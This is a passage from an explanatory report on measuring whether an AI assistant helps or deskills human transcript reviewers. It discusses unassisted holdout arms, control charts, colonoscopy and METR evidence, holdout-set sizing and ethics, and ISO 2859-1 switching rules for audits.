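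The archive becomes less reliable with use. Reviewers may remember a transcript, so each person should see it only once. If the organisation shares archived items with the developer, the developer may train the assistant on them. After a year or two, the archive may no longer resemble the current work. It also contains only problems that somebody once found. If reviewers judge each of the 200 problems once per round, the organisation has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity of about 13 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller fall.

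A reserve group of reviewers who rarely use the assistant can show whether using it has changed the other reviewers. Suppose the regular reviewers' unaided sensitivity falls from 70% to 60% over a year, while the reserve group's falls from 70% to 67%. Both groups judge the same mix of transcripts, so about 3 points of the decline probably come from harder transcripts and the other 7 from something that affected only the regular reviewers.

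This reasoning assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The organisation should choose the reserve group at random, because volunteers may be the sceptics whom Beck and colleagues found to be more accurate. A small group also sees few real problems, about 10 in every 1,000 transcripts, so measuring a 7-point difference on ordinary work would take years. Archived or seeded items can speed this up.

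A *control chart* shows when something changed. The organisation plots a result every month and investigates if it crosses a limit, conventionally three standard errors from the long-run average. For example, auditors who re-review 2,500 cleared transcripts a month find about five missed problems on average if they recognise every one. Twelve or more would cross the upper limit, which would happen by chance in about one month in 300. If the total number of missed problems doubled from 40 to 80, the chart would cross the limit in about one month in three, so the organisation would typically wait three months for a warning.

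A control chart of the number of flags reacts faster. If reviewers flag 400 transcripts a month on average, the total should vary by chance between about 340 and 460. A jump to 500 could mean more problems or more false alarms. The organisation also needs the archive and the reserve group because the chart cannot identify the cause of a change.

| Cause | Assistant's verdicts on archived items | Regular reviewers' unaided results on archived items | Reserve group's results on new items |
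|---|---|---|---|
| New version of the assistant | Change | Stay the same | Stay the same |
| Regular reviewers lose skill | Stay the same | Get worse | Stay the same |
| Items change | Stay the same | Stay the same | Change |

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that using AI can weaken unaided performance comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

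Four Polish centres introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial, which switched it on for some days and off for others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

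The trial randomised the use of AI by date but did not randomise the before-and-after comparison. The later patients were younger (median age 59, compared with 62), which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust fully for the reason for the examination, which was unknown for more than a third of patients. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so it could not rule out a seasonal change or an existing trend. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists these alternatives and reports finding no other direct evidence of lost skill from medical AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

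The detection rate does not measure sensitivity, because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma that the doctor missed. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so any additional missed growths may have been mostly less dangerous ones. But advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to show whether this was so.

In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the result is no reason to give up AI. They say that when software reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to others, which becomes unsafe only if nobody maintains the skills needed when the software fails. They recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular work with the AI switched off. Another letter, by Levartovsky and Kopylov, cites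 an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the image when they used AI, perhaps because they were waiting for its marks.

Three of the Polish researchers replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses. They also pointed out that a randomised trial will exaggerate the benefit of AI if doctors in the group without AI use AI on other days and have lost some skill.

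A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
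|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, though, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish decline. The inexperienced doctors gained more than a year of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

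The two studies also measured different things. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once people stop using the software.

An unassisted arm usually resembles the Polish situation, since its reviewers use the assistant for the rest of their work. It therefore measures how well they work unaided after months of using the assistant. An organisation needs that figure to decide whether it could switch the assistant off now. To judge whether introducing the assistant was a good idea, it needs unaided results collected before anyone gets access.

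### Developers who declined to work without AI

People who are used to an assistant may refuse to work without it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem when it tried to measure how AI affects programmers' speed. In its first experiment, with data from February to June 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

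METR (2026) reported that tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for developers who had also been in the first experiment, and 4% less for new recruits. Both 95% intervals included no effect. METR considered even these figures unreliable, because the developers were avoiding work without AI in several ways:

- More of them declined to take part, since half of their tasks would have to be done without AI.
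- Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.
- Some were less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of them.

One developer wrote, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people from taking part.

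METR believes that its results understate the time saved, because the missing developers and tasks were probably those that gained most from AI. For example, suppose AI halves the time for 50 tasks and makes no difference to another 50 of the same length, saving 25% overall. If developers withhold half of the tasks on which AI helps, the experiment contains 25 of those and 50 of the others, and the measured saving falls to 17%.

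If developers withhold a task before random assignment, the comparison stays fair but covers only the remaining tasks. Abandoning a task after assignment makes the comparison unfair, since the tasks that developers finish without AI may be easier than those they finish with it.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, higher pay and a fixed set of tasks. It also discusses having each developer use AI for every task or for none. That would give developers less reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more reason not to take part.

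### Staffing an unassisted arm

Unlike METR, an organisation can choose which transcripts its reviewers read, so it can prevent most selection of items by assigning them automatically. Selection of people is harder to prevent. Suppose half of the reviewers catch 80% of problems unaided and the other half catch 60%, for an average of 70%. If half of the weaker group avoid unassisted work, the unassisted average rises to about 73%, which makes the assistant appear less useful than it is.

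Unassisted review should be an ordinary part of every reviewer's job, in short blocks assigned at random, such as one morning a fortnight. Reviewing without AI may take longer, so the organisation should lower the quota for those mornings. Otherwise, reviewers will have a reason to rush or secretly use a chatbot. Regular blocks also give reviewers the practice without AI that van de Sande and colleagues recommend.

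If someone declines an unassisted transcript, the organisation should give it to another unassisted reviewer chosen at random, so that it stays in its assigned arm. It should record every refusal and report the number with the results. If many reviewers refuse, it should compare their assisted results with everyone else's to see whether the remaining unassisted reviewers are typical.

### What an unassisted arm costs

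If the organisation in the example sends a random 5% of its transcripts to an unassisted arm, reviewers judge 1,000 transcripts a month without the assistant. These contain about 10 real problems, of which reviewers would catch 8 with assistance and 7 without, so the organisation misses about one more problem a month. If an assisted and an unassisted reviewer both judge the same 1,000 transcripts, they would together catch those 8 problems and probably one more, but the organisation would have to pay for 1,000 extra reviews a month.

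A small unassisted arm loses fewer problems each month but takes much longer to produce a result. The next table uses the earlier sample-size formulas to compare three ways of collecting enough data for an 80% chance of detecting the net effect.

| Design | Time needed | Problems lost | Extra reviews |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Half of all transcripts unassisted | 1 year | 118 | 0 |
| 5% of transcripts unassisted | Nearly 5 years | 58 | 0 |
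| 1,000 transcripts a month reviewed both ways | 27 months | 0 | 27,000 |

A permanent 5% unassisted arm can therefore help detect large changes, but it cannot establish a modest net effect in a reasonable time. An organisation could use equal arms when it first introduces an assistant, while nobody knows whether withholding it does harm, and reduce the unassisted arm once the benefit is clear.

### The best size for a holdout set

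Medical statisticians have studied a similar trade-off for risk scores. A score estimates a patient's chance of an illness, and doctors treat the patients at highest risk. If the treatment works, fewer of these patients fall ill, so a new version of the score trained on their records would underestimate the risk for similar patients. To avoid this, statisticians train the new version only on records from a *holdout set*, a group of patients whose doctors don't see the score.

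Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, calculate how large this group should be. If *n* of *N* patients are in the holdout set, the total cost is:

total cost = *k*₁*n* + *k*₂(*n*)(*N* − *n*)

Here *k*₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, for example the chance of falling ill. The average cost for everyone else, *k*₂(*n*), falls as *n* grows, because more data make the new score more accurate. The holdout set should be large enough to give the other patients a good score without leaving too many patients with no score. At the best size, holding out one more patient would harm that patient as much as it would help all the others combined.

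Suppose the average cost with a score is *c* + *a*/*n*, where *c* is the cost with a perfect score and *a* measures how much inaccuracy matters. When *n* is much smaller than *N*, the total cost is lowest at approximately:

*n* = √(*aN* / (*k*₁ − *c*))

The best holdout size therefore grows with the square root of the population. A population four times as large needs a holdout set only twice as large, so the percentage held out is halved.

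Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply their method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimate that the best holdout set contains 10,271 women, or about 2.6%. A second method gives 13,313, with almost the same expected number of cases, so the exact size matters little near the best value. They advise making the set slightly too large, because the expected number of cases can rise faster when it is too small. They used artificial data designed to resemble the score's original data, which they could not access.

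These percentages don't apply to an audit, because an audit uses the unassisted items to measure an effect, not to train a model. But in an audit too, a large organisation can withhold its assistant from a smaller share of items than a small one can.

The calculation also assumes that a doctor treats patients without a score as if the score didn't exist. A doctor who uses the score for other patients may learn which factors affect it and apply that knowledge to everyone. Reviewers could do the same with an assistant, or come to expect it to catch certain problems. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest giving each group of patients its own staff where this is ethically acceptable. But with few staff, a difference between the groups could come from who works in them rather than from the score.

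### Whether withholding help is ethical

A patient in a holdout set gives up a possible benefit so that others will have a better score. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, set out the objections to this. Doctors should act in the interest of the patient in front of them, and patients may reasonably expect their doctor to use every available tool. Randomised trials are usually justified by uncertainty about which treatment is better, but a health service uses a holdout set after it has concluded that the score helps.

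But a score that becomes less accurate harms everyone who relies on it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that refusing to use a holdout set can therefore be the less ethical choice. According to Chislett and colleagues, a health service must choose between leaving the score alone, updating it without a holdout set and updating it with one, and each option violates some ethical principle.

Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers are rarely typical, so the new score may work badly for groups that seldom volunteer. A random draw shares the burden fairly but usually means not asking for consent. Holding out whole hospitals or districts gives everyone in the same place the same care, but care then differs between places.

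Chislett and colleagues conclude that the answer depends on what happens to a patient without a score. They contrast two cases:

- A Scottish score called SPARRA predicts the risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year. Doctors consider many other things as well, so withholding it would probably do little immediate harm, and a holdout set may be defensible.
- The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff every 15 minutes if a patient may be developing sepsis, which can kill quickly. Withholding its warnings would be a serious violation of research ethics even with the patient's consent.

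The benefit of an assistant may also be less certain than it seems. In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers noted that randomised trials had found higher detection with AI, while many observational studies had found no improvement. When the benefit is unknown, withholding the assistant may not be a loss.

In transcript review, an organisation usually cannot ask for consent from the people an undetected problem could harm. Reviewing items twice, once with assistance and once without, avoids most of the ethical difficulty because every item still gets an assisted review. Randomly withholding assistance is easier to defend for tests in a closed environment, where a missed problem harms nobody immediately. If missing a problem in a transcript could let a dangerous agent into public use within days, the organisation should pay for the second review.

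### Thresholds and switching rules

An organisation should decide how it will respond to an audit before it sees the results. Otherwise, managers who like the assistant can dismiss a bad month, and those who dislike it can treat one unlucky sample as proof against it. The next table gives a hypothetical set of rules.

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| Auditors find six or more missed problems among 2,500 cleared transcripts | Review all of the month's cleared transcripts again |
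| A new version of the assistant flags at least 10 fewer archived problems than the old one | Keep the old version |
| Unaided sensitivity on archived problems falls by at least 13 points | Schedule more unassisted work |
| Unassisted reviewers catch significantly more of the problems that the assistant misses | Have reviewers commit to a verdict before seeing the assistant's |

Auditors who know that a sixth miss will require another 19,600 reviews may hesitate to report it. The organisation should hide the running total from them and have someone else confirm the problems they report. It should also investigate any extremely serious miss, whatever the total.

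Factories have long used rules that respond to a run of results. Under the international standard ISO 2859-1, an inspector begins with normal inspection, moves to tightened inspection when quality declines and may move to reduced inspection when it is consistently good. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives these rules:

- **Normal to tightened:** two out of five or fewer consecutive batches fail.
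- **Tightened to normal:** five consecutive batches pass.
- **Normal to reduced:** a running score of good results reaches at least 30.
- **Reduced to normal:** one batch fails.
- **Stop accepting batches by sampling:** five batches fail under tightened inspection.

According to the third edition of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the rules protect the buyer when quality falls and give the producer a reason to keep it high. The new edition also allows an inspector to skip randomly chosen batches from a producer with a good record. The previous edition, ISO (1999), covered data, records and administrative procedures, so applying the method to review work is plausible.

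The earlier acceptance plan, which audits 2,500 cleared transcripts and allows up to five misses, could serve as normal inspection. Tightened inspection could allow only four misses. The table assumes that auditors recognise every problem they read.

| Missed problems in a month | Passes normal inspection | Passes tightened inspection | Chance of moving to tightened inspection within five months |
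|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 97% | 90% | 1% |
| 40 | 60% | 41% | 67% |
| 80 | 5% | 2% | Almost 100% |

A single audit often passes a month's work that contains 40 missed problems, but if that rate continues, two audits are likely to fail within five months. The switching rule therefore catches mediocre work that one audit would miss, and it rarely penalizes good work for one unlucky sample.

An organisation that inspects monthly batches needs at least five months to return from tightened to normal inspection, and the developer may replace the assistant in that time. ISO intends the standard for a continuing series of batches from one producer using one process, and says to apply it separately to each process. A new version of the assistant is arguably a new process. If so, the organisation should restart its count and not carry over reduced inspection from an older version.

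### When unaided people judge poorly

An unassisted baseline may be worthless when people judge poorly without AI. Some transcripts may be so long or technical that unaided reviewers miss nearly every problem. Any assistant would look good compared with such reviewers, and their verdicts would be little help in identifying which transcripts contain problems.

The baseline can be useful even if unaided reviewers do worse than the assistant overall. In the example, they catch fewer problems than the assistant flags, but they catch 30 of the 50 that it misses. The organisation should therefore check how many of the assistant's misses unaided reviewers catch. As long as they catch a fair share, the evaluation gets worse when a reviewer stops looking for problems independently.

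The objection is much stronger if unaided reviewers catch only 10% of problems. Auditors would then recognise about 4 of the 40 problems among the 19,600 cleared transcripts. They would have to read about 10,300 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding even one, so an audit that found none would mean almost nothing.

The assistant can only cost reviewers catches they would have made without it, so by Kallus's rule it could induce at most 20 misses among the 200 problems. The organisation should worry less about reviewers deferring to the assistant and more about problems that neither the reviewers nor the assistant can find.

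The organisation also needs to know why unaided performance is poor. If reviewers caught 70% of the archived problems three years ago and now catch 40%, they have probably lost skill, and regular unassisted work may restore it. If they never did well on such problems, the organisation needs auditors with more expertise or more time.

Seeded items remain useful because the supervisor knows where the problem is even if no unaided reviewer could find it. An organisation can plant problems that the assistant is known to miss and measure how often assisted reviewers catch them. If the reviewers almost never do, human review adds little protection against those problems.

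Delayed outcomes, such as incidents traced back to cleared transcripts, don't depend on a reviewer's judgement. With random assignment, the organisation can compare the number of these incidents in each arm, much as the MASAI trial compared interval cancers. But if only one missed problem in 20 leads to a known incident, 40 misses a month would produce about two incidents. Comparing the arms would take years of data, so the organisation should record the arm and assistant version for each transcript.
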